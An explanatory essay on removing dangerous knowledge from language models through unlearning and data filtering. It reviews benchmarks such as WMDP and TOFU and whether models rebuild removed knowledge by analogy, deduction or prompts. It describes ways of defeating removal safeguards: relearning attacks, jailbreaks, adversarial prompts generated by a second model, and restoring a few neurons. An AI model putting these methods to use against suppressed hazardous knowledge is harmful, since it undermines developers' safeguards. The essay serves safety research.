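# Can a language model rebuild removed dangerous knowledge by analogy from what it keeps?

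## Removing knowledge from a language model, and four ways it can come back

Knowledge removal is the attempt to make a language model lack certain dangerous knowledge while it keeps everything else. Developers can alter a trained model so that it loses the knowledge (unlearning), or keep the material out of the text on which the model trains (pretraining data filtering). Both methods leave a great deal of harmless knowledge in place. Some of it is similar in structure to what was removed, and current models can reason from it. A model might therefore rebuild a removed subject from a neighbouring one. How much protection removal can give depends on whether this happens.

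### What there is to remove

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, used together to predict what comes next in a text. During training, an algorithm processes enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Nobody enters facts directly. If the text often mentions that Paris is the capital of France, training adjusts the weights to make "Paris" a likely continuation of "The capital of France is", and those same weights also affect predictions in many other sentences about cities and countries. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to mid-2026, describes the resulting knowledge as distributed and entangled, meaning that a change aimed at one fact can disturb unrelated ones.

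Knowledge is hard to delete from a language model. A company can remove a customer from a database by erasing a row, but a model has no rows, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out. Developers can delete a document from the training text before training starts, but they usually want to remove something the model has drawn from many documents, such as the general idea of Spiderman, which no single document contains.

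Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is the usual safeguard, but it leaves the knowledge in the model, and people get around it with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat the training. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for removing the knowledge because a model that lacks it can't reveal it even when jailbroken. The argument is stronger for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change, because users can also train the refusals out of them.

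Unlike refusal, removal leaves a model unable to help legitimate users who need the hazardous knowledge. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning that the same facts can help both a vaccine researcher and an attacker. Li and colleagues suggest that a company could offer the public the model without this knowledge and keep the full model for vetted users, but this works only while the company controls access.

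### Unlearning and filtering

Unlearning starts from two bodies of text, a forget set containing the material the model should lose and a retain set on which it should perform as well as before. The training procedure tries to improve a score, called the unlearning objective, by lowering the model's performance on the forget set while keeping it steady on the retain set.

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, give one of the simplest versions, known as gradient difference. Write L(F) for the model's average error on the forget set and L(R) for its average error on the retain set. Ordinary training makes errors smaller. Gradient difference makes this quantity smaller instead:

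−L(F) + L(R)

The minus sign rewards the model for errors on the forget set, and the other term penalizes errors on the retain set. Without the retain term, the method is plain gradient ascent, which does more damage to the rest of the model. Even methods with a retain term can ruin the model. When Maini and colleagues asked one unlearned model about an author's future plans, its answer trailed off into "running running running".

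Other methods act on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between question and answer. Li and colleagues' method, RMU, disrupts the activations when the model reads hazardous text and penalises any change from the original activations when it reads harmless text. They had collected harmless papers in biology and computing for the retain set, but found that general encyclopedia text worked better, because text too close to the forget set risked teaching the model the forgotten material again. This left nothing in the retain set to mark where hazardous virology stops, so the model lost introductory virology as well.

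Unlearning is usually judged by comparison with a model that was never trained on the forget set. Exact unlearning is any procedure whose result is statistically indistinguishable from such a model. The obvious method is to discard the old model and train a new one on the retain set alone, but for a large model that means paying for the whole training run again. Some exact methods reduce the computation by splitting the training data into parts and storing intermediate copies of the model, so that only the stages affected by a deletion need to be rerun. A developer has to set this up before training (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*), so it doesn't help with a model that already exists.

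Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to get a result similar to retraining without the forget set, using a small fraction of the computation. A few approximate methods have a mathematical bound on how far the result can differ from a retrained model, but most of those used on language models do not. Bogen and colleagues prefer to call these methods suppression rather than removal, because they make certain outputs less likely. Shankar and colleagues distinguish three levels: a model may only stop producing the material, its internal traces of the material may also weaken, or it may be equivalent to a model retrained without the forget set. They found no method that reaches the third level.

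Filtering gets the same result as exact unlearning without retraining. The developer removes hazardous documents from the training text, then trains the model once. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering for open-weight models, describes a multi-stage filter that accounted for less than 1 percent of the training computation, far less than retraining requires. However, a developer who discovers a new hazard after training can filter only the next model.

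Filtering and exact unlearning guarantee only that the removed documents have no influence on the model. The model may still infer what they contained from the documents that remain. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a model trained without any text containing a particular phone number, which may still produce that number because it has learned from others what phone numbers look like. Guessing a phone number by luck is not much of a threat, but a model can do better than luck when the removed knowledge has more structure.

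### Two benchmarks

Because researchers can't safely publish a list of dangerous facts to test models on, Li and colleagues built a stand-in, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions were written by specialists on topics close to real hazards or leading up to them, then screened to remove anything sensitive. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) counts roughly 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Researchers score a model on both WMDP and a general test such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. A good unlearning method lowers the WMDP score to 25 percent, the rate for blind guessing, and leaves the MMLU score unchanged. When Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, its WMDP biology score fell from 63.7 to 31.2 percent, while its MMLU score fell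 from 58.1 to 57.1.

Li and colleagues also tested the unlearned model on 122 biology questions they had held back as too sensitive to publish. It did about as badly on those as on the public ones, so the effect extended beyond the published test. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to look for leftover knowledge, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They took this as a sign that the method does more than hide the knowledge superficially.

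The fall in score doesn't show that the model is unable to work the answers out. The scoring takes whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most probable immediately after the question, so the model can't write out intermediate steps. A model that could reach the right answer in ten lines of reasoning may therefore fail the item. Bogen and colleagues similarly complain that WMDP's format leaves out open-ended reasoning. This simplification is tolerable for most purposes, but it nearly disqualifies the test as a way to find out whether models rebuild what they have lost, because most rebuilding would take reasoning steps that the test doesn't allow.

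TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, avoids hazardous subjects. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained two small models on all of them. The unlearning methods then had to erase 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the authors do not exist, no model could have learned about them anywhere else, and it takes little compute to train a reference model that never saw the ones on the forget list. For each question, the researchers computed the probability a model assigned to several wrong answers relative to a reworded right one. They then tested statistically whether the unlearned model's ratios differed from the reference model's.

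Maini and colleagues tried four unlearning methods. With only 2 authors to forget, every resulting model was distinguishable from the reference on the test. With more authors to forget, some models were indistinguishable from the reference, but they had become unusable. Unlearning also tends to damage knowledge that resembles the forget set. In one run that the researchers followed closely, knowledge of the other invented authors suffered most, knowledge of real authors less, and general facts about the world hardly at all.

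*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. TOFU is a good test of whether facts have gone but a poor test of whether a model can rebuild them. Maini and colleagues deliberately varied the fictional authors' birthplaces, genres and parents' jobs, so knowing one author's life helps little in guessing another's.

### Four ways back

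Suppose a developer wants a model to forget one chess opening, the Caro-Kann Defence. White starts by moving the king's pawn two squares, and Black answers by moving the pawn on the c-file one square (written 1.e4 c6). Black plans to move the queen's pawn to d5 next, where the c-pawn protects it. The developer puts every description of the Caro-Kann into the forget set, keeps the rest of chess in the retain set, and runs an unlearning method. The model now fails every question about the opening. A month later, a user gets the same model to describe it correctly.

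The simplest explanation is that the knowledge was never removed. Unlearning stopped the model from answering the usual question, but the weights still held the moves, and a differently worded question retrieved them. Researchers call this residual knowledge. It can also surface through relearning, the return of unlearned knowledge after further training. If a little extra training on text that never mentions the Caro-Kann brings the opening back, the opening was most likely still in the weights.

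The model may also have deduced the opening from facts that remained. Suppose the developer removed every description of the Caro-Kann but overlooked a table that lists two of its branches, the Panov Attack and the Two Knights Variation, move by move. Both begin 1.e4 c6 and then diverge. A defence has to include at least one move by Black, so the Caro-Kann can only be 1.e4 c6. This deduction requires no feel for chess, and its conclusion is certain if the table is correct. To prevent it, the developer can remove enough of the surrounding facts that the target no longer follows from what is left, which researchers call deep unlearning.

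Analogy carries relations from a known case, the source, to another case, the target, by matching their parts. Here the source is the French Defence, 1.e4 e6, which the model still knows. In the French, Black moves the e-pawn one square so that it guards a coming push to d5. The c-pawn is the only other pawn that can do this, and a model that puts it in the e-pawn's role arrives at the Caro-Kann. The model can also correctly infer that after the push to d5, White can advance the attacked pawn, exchange it or defend it with a knight, as in the French. But the French has a well-known drawback, which is that the pawn on e6 shuts in one of Black's bishops. Carrying that over gives a false result, because a pawn on c6 leaves the bishop's diagonal open, which is a large part of the Caro-Kann's appeal. Analogy therefore yields both good and bad conjectures, and somebody has to check them.

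Finally, the knowledge may have come from outside the model. The user may have pasted the moves into the conversation, the model may have looked them up with a search tool, or a third party may have trained it on a chess book. When the material comes through the conversation and the weights don't change, this is in-context recovery. Neither removal methods nor filtering can prevent it. *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtered models can still use harmful knowledge supplied in a prompt.

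Papers on the limits of unlearning often mix these explanations. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that has the concepts of ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped thing that gallops is a zebra. The developer removes "tiger" perfectly but has to keep "striped", because the model needs it for "zebra". A user then describes a tiger in the prompt, and the model reasons about tigers as well as it did before. The paper concludes that even exact unlearning cannot control what a model does, and that developers will need to filter prompts and answers too. The argument seems right to me, but the knowledge returns partly by supply and partly by deduction, since the user provides the definition and the model reasons from it using the concepts it kept.

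Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) come nearer to analogy in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, where they warn that a model may reconstruct a removed capability by "recombining retained benign knowledge". This is one of their reasons for thinking that unlearning is better suited to deleting particular personal data than to controlling what a model can do. Recombining covers both strict inference and loose resemblance, which call for different defences. Bogen and colleagues describe a model that has lost all data about one person but still infers that person's state of health from a few details in the prompt and what it learned about similar people. This is partly analogy and partly outside supply. In their CommonCanvas example, the knowledge was never removed. This image generator draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse, although its training set held no unlicensed copyrighted pictures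 of him, because the set included people's own photographs with Mickey in them.

The distinction matters because each explanation requires a different fix. Residual knowledge requires a better unlearning method, deduction requires a larger forget set, and outside supply requires controls on what goes into the model and what comes out. If the cause is analogy, the developer may have to remove the French Defence as well, and then whatever resembles it, with no obvious place to stop.

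Yet a correct answer looks the same whichever way it came about. If accuracy recovers after an experimenter removes some knowledge and applies pressure, this shows that the safeguard failed, but not that the model rebuilt the knowledge, let alone by analogy. Telling the four explanations apart requires controls. A model that never trained on the Caro-Kann has no residue of it to fall back on, provided the filter missed nothing. A prompt without hints rules out outside supply, and a check of the kept facts shows whether the answer follows from them. To test for analogy, an experimenter can remove the French Defence too and see whether the answers about the Caro-Kann get worse. Mistakes can also point to analogy. A model that otherwise explains the Caro-Kann correctly but describes the bishop as shut in has probably drawn on the French.

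## Three views on whether removed knowledge stays removed

Some researchers argue that removal is bound to fail in any model that reasons well, because the model can rebuild what it lost. Others think removal would work if developers actually removed the knowledge, but that current methods mostly hide it. A third, more practical group doesn't expect removal to be complete and asks how much more time, money and skill misuse takes after removal.

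### Removal cannot hold in a capable model

Shumailov and colleagues divide knowledge into axioms and theorems. Axioms are the smallest units, such as what "striped" means, and theorems are whatever a model can define or derive from them. In their example of the tiger and the zebra, "tiger" is a theorem, so a model can lose it and keep every axiom used to define it.

They also separate two purposes of unlearning. For privacy, the aim is to erase the influence of particular documents, and a model retrained without those documents meets it by definition. For what they call content regulation, the aim is a model that can't do a certain thing, whichever documents taught it. Retraining doesn't secure that, because a user can bring the knowledge back in a prompt. Write M for the original model, M̂ for the unlearned one and X for questions about the removed subject. What Shumailov and colleagues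 call "ununlearning" has succeeded when

M(X) ≈ M̂(prompt + X)

In words, the unlearned model with a suitable prompt answers about as well as the original does without one. Their case, in steps, is this:

1. Harmful knowledge is largely derived, and the basic knowledge beneath it also supports harmless subjects.
2. Developers want to keep the harmless subjects, so the basic knowledge stays in the model.
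3. A capable model can take a description from a prompt and reason about the thing described, even if its training never covered it.
4. No unlearning method can do better than a model that never trained on the removed material.
5. Such a model still has the basic knowledge and can still reason from a prompt.

Therefore even exact unlearning can't stop a model from behaving as if it had the removed knowledge.

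Because the fourth premise assumes a perfect unlearning method, no later improvement in unlearning can answer the argument. Shumailov and colleagues propose filtering prompts and answers, but they have limited confidence in this remedy because whether a request is harmful depends on its context, and a user can split a forbidden task into questions that each seem harmless. Teaching a model that a subject is off limits requires foreseeing every misuse, and a user can learn from a refusal which request was worth making. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need a way to limit a model's reasoning that works whatever the prompt contains, but they don't say what it would be.

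One reply is that a person who can supply the missing knowledge already has it. A user who pastes in the moves of the Caro-Kann learns little when the model repeats them. *Deep Ignorance* makes a similar point about search tools, which a person could use without a model. But this covers only users who supply the answer themselves. A user might ask for a response to 1.e4 that prepares a push to d5 and leaves the bishop free, without knowing that such an opening exists. That user has supplied only a goal, and the model does the valuable work of finding the moves.

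A second argument for the same view is that dangerous and harmless abilities cannot be separated, and it applies even when the user supplies nothing. Writing secure software requires understanding how software fails, which an attacker can use too. Comforting someone in a crisis requires understanding what makes people vulnerable, and so does manipulating them. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, which tends to sit in one place, from a capability, which comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, sometimes across several subjects. Each piece may be harmless, so the developer has no obvious document to put in the forget set.

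Even when a developer has documents to remove, the model may have learned more from them than their contents. *Position* (2026), which argues against loose use of the word "unlearning", calls this a derived capability. For example, a model can learn a general reasoning skill from worked solutions in the forget set and keep that skill after it stops reproducing the solutions.

The same trouble arises with single facts, because a model can deduce a deleted fact from others that stay, as it could find the Caro-Kann from a table of its branches. Set out in full, the inseparability argument runs:

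1. The abilities that serve harmful purposes are mostly the ones that serve good purposes, so developers will keep them.
2. If the kept facts imply a removed fact, a model that reasons well can derive it again.
3. To prevent this, the developer has to remove some of the kept facts, weaken the model's reasoning in general, or train the model not to draw this one inference.
4. Removing more facts costs harmless knowledge, and weakening reasoning in general ruins the model.
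5. Training tends to find simple rules, and "draw every inference except this one" is not simple. The exception will therefore be easy to get round, or it will damage other reasoning.

Therefore nobody can cleanly remove well-connected knowledge from a model that reasons well.

The fifth premise is the least secure because it rests on a general tendency of neural networks, not on any attempt to train such an exception. The conclusion also applies only to well-connected knowledge. People who make this argument usually accept that unlearning may suit rare facts and private data, such as phone numbers, because little else implies them. At the opposite extreme, Bogen and colleagues point out that someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry curriculum, and that removing the whole curriculum to prevent this would go too far. Most hazardous knowledge lies between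 these extremes, and the dispute is about how strongly other knowledge implies it.

A third argument is aimed at filtering. A filter removes documents about a subject, but other documents keep what one critic called "shadows" of it. Imagine that a developer filters out every text on the Caro-Kann. A novel may still describe a player who always answers the king's pawn with a modest move on the c-file. A tournament report may complain of a solid defence that gives White nothing to attack. Chess manuals still explain why pawns support one another and why bishops need open diagonals. No single text gives the opening away, but a good reasoner with all of them might find it. The steps are:

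1. Filters remove texts about a subject, not every text that touches on it.
2. The remaining texts contain fragments of the subject, along with general principles that connect the fragments.
3. The better a model reasons, the fewer fragments it needs.
4. The reasoning that joins the fragments is also what makes the model useful, so the developer can't take it out.

Therefore the protection that filtering gives shrinks as models improve.

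In 2025 someone could still object that language models were bad at anything resembling innovation. Proponents of the argument can answer that if the fragments are plentiful, joining them takes less invention than rediscovering the subject from nothing. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall an early case of a model learning from leftover text. GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents, some of which quoted a phrase or two of French, and it picked up basic French. Since those phrases were in French, the case shows that a model can learn from small amounts of text that slip past a filter, but not that it can infer a subject from texts about something else.

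### Removal can hold if it is real

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Fabien Roger (2024) accepts that current unlearning fails and blames the methods. He counts a fact as removed only if it is no longer in the weights. To check, a developer can retrain the model on some of the facts it should have lost, then test it on others that the retraining doesn't help it guess. If the model improves on those, they were still in the weights. Every method that Aghyad Deeb and Roger tried failed this test, and Roger considers those methods much closer to training a model to refuse than to removing information.

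The case for real removal can be put as follows:

1. Current unlearning methods suppress information and leave it in the weights.
2. When knowledge comes back after suppression, that shows a failure of the method and tells us nothing about real removal.
3. Developers could take information out of the weights, or keep it from getting there.
4. Much hazardous knowledge is specific detail that follows from no general principle. People found it by observation and experiment.
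5. A model without such a detail can't reason its way to it, or can do so only with long effort that a monitor could notice.

Therefore real removal would hold for a large and important part of hazardous knowledge.

Chess illustrates the fourth premise. A strong player who had never heard of the Caro-Kann could find the move 1...c6 and the reasons for it, but could never work out that the opening is named after Horatio Caro and Marcus Kann, because nothing in the game implies their names. Removal can work if hazardous knowledge is mostly like the names, but if it is mostly like the move, the critics are right.

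For the third premise, Roger offers three hopes. The first is to train the model on documents with false information mixed in, so that it can't tell which of its beliefs about the subject are true. The simplest version did not work, and Roger sees other problems, such as users receiving the false facts or people compiling lists of them. The second is to understand how training writes information into the weights well enough to reverse the process. The third is filtering, though Roger concedes to the critics that the filter has to remove enough that a large model can't guess the forbidden facts, but not so much that the model does worse on neighbouring subjects. The developer also has to get this right on the first large training run, because experiments on small models are an imperfect guide.

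Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that training a model to give the right outputs cannot remove knowledge robustly, even when those outputs come from an ideal model that never saw the material. They propose training a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. The new model is unlikely to learn knowledge that remains in the old model but doesn't appear in its outputs.

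Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject before training. When the model trains on text labelled as belonging to that subject, the algorithm changes only the reserved part. When it trains on text labelled harmless, the algorithm switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Unlabelled texts can change any weights, but those on the unwanted subject mostly change the reserved ones. The method therefore tolerates labelling mistakes that would let material through an ordinary filter.

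*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to models built from many smaller networks called experts. The method moves hazardous knowledge into particular experts and then deletes those experts. The model also loses other knowledge, mainly of adjacent subjects. This is a drawback, but it could also make the removal more secure, since adjacent subjects would be the first source of analogies for rebuilding what was removed.

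Filtering depends on being able to tell harmful text from harmless text. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored each training document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. They conclude that developers can separate harmful from harmless text effectively, but how precisely they can do so remains an open question, because general scientific knowledge has both harmful and harmless uses. In their work, an overly aggressive filter did most of its damage to chemistry and biology. *Deep Ignorance* offers the guess that filtering works well for precise knowledge found in few documents and badly for tendencies such as rudeness, which require no special knowledge.

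Roger doesn't claim that removal works for everything, and sorts information by how hard it would be to recover:

| Kind of information | Examples | What removal can do |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard to rediscover | Virology; who runs the company that built the model | Helps even if the model reasons well without writing its steps down |
| Possible to rediscover with enough thinking | Known types of software flaw; known ways of persuading people | Helps if someone monitors the model's written reasoning |
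| Allowed knowledge used for a forbidden purpose | Security skills taught to students and used by criminals | Nothing |
| Removed knowledge that the model rediscovers or receives in a prompt | Any subject | Nothing |

In the last row, Roger concedes the point that Shumailov and colleagues make about prompts. Roger also expects that row to grow as models become more powerful, and does not think removal would restrain a radically superintelligent system. But Roger claims it would help during a critical period, when models are already useful and dangerous but still find specialised facts hard to rediscover. The disagreement with the critics is therefore partly about timing. Even if any sufficiently capable model could rebuild the removed knowledge, a particular model may not be able to do so in the years when a developer relies on the safeguard.

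The written reasoning in the second row matters because it lets people see rediscovery happen. A model that has memorised a list of persuasion techniques can use one without any visible preparation, but a model that has to invent the technique may need pages of reasoning, which a monitor can read. Such monitoring works only while models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems and what they write reflects how they reached the answer.

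A commenter on Roger's essay raised a difficulty that bears on analogy. Suppose someone removed everything about Harry Potter from a model, and nothing else. The model might be left with a hole in the shape of Harry Potter, because everything connected to him would still be in place. A little retraining might then let the model fill in the rest, although none of it was in the weights. Roger replied that if the hole is so easy to fill, there is no assurance that someone misusing the model couldn't fill it too. That is a sound answer for safety, but it means that a model can fail Roger's test either by keeping the facts or by being able to rebuild them. Choosing facts that don't help in guessing one another is supposed to rule out the second, but facts in real subjects are rarely that independent.

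### Removal is a matter of cost

Arguments about whether removal can hold assume that it has to be complete to be useful. Few safeguards meet that standard. A bicycle lock is worth having although a thief with the right tools can cut it, because most thieves don't carry those tools and the rest lose time. Some researchers defend removal in the same way:

1. A person with enough time, money and skill can defeat almost any safeguard on a model.
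2. Most people who might misuse a model are short of at least one of these.
3. Removal increases how much of them a person needs.
4. Some people will give up when the cost rises, and others will take long enough for another safeguard to catch them.

Therefore removal can be worthwhile even if every removed subject can eventually come back.

In a discussion of *unlearning needs to be more selective progress report*, a researcher working on unlearning suggested that preventing a model from ever relearning harmful behaviour may be too ambitious, and preferred to aim for resistance to attacks that need fewer resources. Shilov and colleagues present their method as a complement to other safeguards. On this view, Shumailov and colleagues are right that removal isn't enough on its own, but they hold it to a standard that its defenders never promised it would meet.

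Anyone who argues from cost has to measure it. Rathi and Radford count computation. Take a model trained on filtered text with an amount of computation C, and note how badly it predicts text on the removed subject. Then find the smaller amount C₀ with which a model trained on unfiltered text would do equally badly. The slowdown is

C / C₀

The researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For their largest models, filtering out whole documents caused about a 30-fold slowdown. Filtering out single tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads, caused a slowdown of over 7,000-fold, meaning that the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model that had received less than one seven-thousandth of the training.

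Shilov and colleagues measured how much text an attacker would need to restore removed knowledge. After they removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, the model needed 92 million tokens of further training on biology to match one that had never lost it. When they instead used RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations, the model needed 13 million.

Both numbers measure computation, which may be the wrong thing to count. As *Deep Ignorance* points out, a person who can retrain a model for a hundred steps can usually do it for several thousand at little extra cost. Good training material may be the scarce resource. The WMDP questions and their accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would take rarer expertise. Researchers do not yet understand well how the effort of assembling such a collection relates to the damage it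 can do.

The argument from cost has two weaknesses. First, attackers may need to restore an open-weight model's knowledge only once. After one skilled person has done so and posted the altered weights, everyone else can download them for free, and the average attacker's lack of skill no longer protects anyone. Second, and more relevant to analogy, slowdowns and token counts measure how much training it takes to teach a model a subject again, not how much reasoning the model needs to work the subject out. If a model can rebuild the Caro-Kann from the French Defence in one conversation, recovery takes a few minutes of reasoning, however many million tokens of retraining the removal would withstand. The argument can account for this only if someone also measures the reasoning required.

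### What the dispute depends on

Experiments can address much of the disagreement, including the most basic question of whether the knowledge that returns was ever gone. The evidence people cite most often against removal is recovery after unlearning, but Roger argues that the knowledge never left the weights. If that is right, those recoveries are very weak evidence about whether a model can rebuild knowledge by reasoning.

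Whether removed knowledge stays removed also depends on how much follows from the facts a developer keeps. Everything that follows from a set of facts under stated rules is called its deductive closure. A model that can apply the rules could rebuild a removed fact that lies inside the closure of the facts it keeps. Shumailov and colleagues assume that dangerous knowledge often lies inside, while Roger assumes that much of it lies outside. Both could be right about different subjects. For a small set of facts with clear rules, researchers can compute the closure and see how many other facts they would have to remove to protect one.

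Analogy is harder to bound than deduction. Even if a removed detail lies outside the deductive closure of what the model keeps, as Roger's argument requires, a similar case could still suggest it. If models can draw only near analogies, within one subject, a developer could remove the neighbouring topics too and accept the loss. That may not be possible if models can also draw far analogies, between subjects that look nothing alike on the surface, because there may be no limited set of topics to remove.

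The most direct test is how well a model does in a field it never learned, where residual knowledge can't explain a right answer. The critics would expect such a model to do clearly better than chance when it has room to reason. If Roger is right, it will do badly on specific details, even if it manages the general principles. Someone who argues from cost would care most about the size of the remaining gap.

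Finally, stronger reasoning may change all of these answers. Both the critics and Roger expect removal to protect less as models improve, though they disagree about how soon. Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown from filtering grew as their models got larger, which seems to point the other way. But their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, and the slowdown measures how well a model predicts medical text, not how well it can reason about medicine. As models grow, a filtered model could fall further behind an unfiltered one in what it has learned about medicine and still become better at working out what it wasn't taught.

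## Whether recovered knowledge was rebuilt or never removed

Researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge from unlearned models by training the models further, rewording questions, and undoing small changes inside the network. Most of these recoveries support Roger's view that the knowledge never left the weights.

Some researchers assume that a model which relearns knowledge quickly must have kept it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that speed has no reliable baseline, because nobody knows how long the model would have taken if the knowledge had been removed. If the extra training includes the forgotten facts, the model may also just be learning them again.

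### The split-facts test

Roger and Deeb's test avoids both problems by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and asking about others. For example, a model might learn randomly chosen birthdays for several hundred made-up people, and a developer might then make it unlearn them all. A tester teaches the model most of the birthdays again and asks about the rest. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help the model guess another's, so if it gets the rest right, it can't have learned them from the retraining or worked them out, and they must have stayed in its weights.

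Retraining the model on some of the birthdays can bring out the others because unlearning often suppresses a whole class of answers at once, and relearning some of them lifts the suppression from all. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger writes that the retraining should make the model "try" to answer. If the weights no longer contain the birthdays, the model can only guess.

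The test approximates an exact definition of removal. Take a question with two plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the right answer, θ the model's weights after ordinary training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has fully removed the fact if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the right answer had been 1949, the unlearned weights would have been the same, apart from the randomness of training. The definition applies only to questions that nobody could answer from general knowledge. Any model that retains a rough description of the organization can rule out a founding date a million years ago, and unlearning methods shouldn't have to prevent that.

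Deeb and Roger tried three methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They applied them to three kinds of knowledge that a model had picked up in pretraining, namely the dates of twentieth-century events, academic subjects from MMLU, and a trimmed version of WMDP. The trimming was necessary because some WMDP questions draw on the same piece of information and others test a skill, so relearning one could help with the next. For each method they calculated a recovery rate:

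recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

Both accuracies are for the held-back facts. For knowledge from pretraining, the rate was at least 88 percent with every method, as long as the rest of the model still worked well after unlearning.

The 88 percent recovery rate overstates how much of the lost knowledge returned, because blind guessing scores 25 percent and so keeps the rate above zero. If the original model scored 60 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 53 percent. The unlearned model would then have regained about four fifths of the original's lead over guessing.

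When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25 percent, the forgotten dates still came back after retraining. The developer's wish to protect other knowledge therefore doesn't explain the failure.

They also checked that retraining doesn't itself teach the held-back facts. They gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen a set of random birthdays, and its best score on the held-back birthdays was 31.2 percent. This is slightly above chance, as expected for the best of several attempts. Many recovery studies need this control because it measures how much a model can gain without stored knowledge.

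The one encouraging result also came from the birthdays. Because these were invented, Deeb and Roger had to teach them to the model in a short extra round of training before unlearning them. RMU again failed, but with the other two methods the recovery rate stayed below 35 percent, so those models scored about as badly as one never trained on the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that such brief training makes only superficial changes to a model, which are easier to reverse. If so, tests on invented facts, including TOFU, may make unlearning look more reliable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

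Retraining might fail to expose facts that unlearning hides one by one. Deeb and Roger tested this on a model that was certain to still hold its facts. They wrote birthdays into the first half of the network, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, while training the model to keep other birthdays of the same kind. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 percent. Retraining on some of these quickly brought accuracy on the rest of them back up to 83 percent.

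Even so, the test can't prove that facts were removed. If the held-back facts return, the weights still held them, but if they don't, the removal method may have hidden each fact in a different part of the network, where retraining on the others can't reach it. The test also can't assess a skill such as programming, because nobody can split a skill into independent pieces.

Deeb and Roger deliberately picked facts that no model could rebuild, so their high recovery rates don't show how often models rebuild facts more closely related to what they still know. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports that related knowledge left in a model can considerably weaken unlearning, because the model can use it to infer the erased fact.

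### Evidence from inside the model

Li and colleagues' probes found almost no leftover knowledge after RMU. Deeb and Roger reply that such probes can miss information that is in the weights but doesn't show up in the activations. Models unlearned with RMU pass the probe test but can still be jailbroken.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons, the small units that make up much of a network, in publicly available models before and after unlearning on the cybersecurity questions in WMDP. Their study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the hazardous knowledge without removing it.

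A Chinese press report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes tests of 23 unlearned models. Some scored close to 25 percent on the usual multiple-choice version of the test. But when the researchers dropped the answer letters and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the wording of the answers, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. In a few models, restoring dozens of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. With one family of methods, including gradient ascent, the right answer seemed to emerge partway through the network and then fall behind other answers near the end.

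These results are hard to explain as rebuilding. The models received no new text about cybersecurity, and they were scored by comparing probabilities, so they could not write out any reasoning. A few dozen neurons are unlikely to have contained the missing facts. The other nine models are harder to interpret, since a low score could mean that the knowledge was gone, that the method had hidden it better, or that unlearning had damaged the model's ability to use it.

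### Recovery through the prompt

Most users can't retrain a model or edit its neurons, but they can change their prompts. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested how much unlearned information prompts can recover. The researchers trained a small model on TOFU's 200 invented authors, then used four unlearning methods to make it forget two of them. Several of the results scored above 0.91 out of 1 on TOFU's comparison with a model that never saw those two authors. A second language model then wrote prompts to draw out the forgotten information and revised the ones that failed, while the unlearned model's weights stayed fixed.

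| Condition | Share of responses that leaked forgotten information |
|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts, no unlearning | 87.5% |
| Adversarial prompts, after unlearning (four methods) | 72.8% to 84.3% |
| Plain questions in seven other languages, after unlearning | 2.95% |

Unlearning therefore reduced the adversarial prompts' success rate by only about 3 to 15 percentage points. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes this as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. The low figure for other languages suggests that the suppression carried over from English and that changing the language alone was not enough to get past it.

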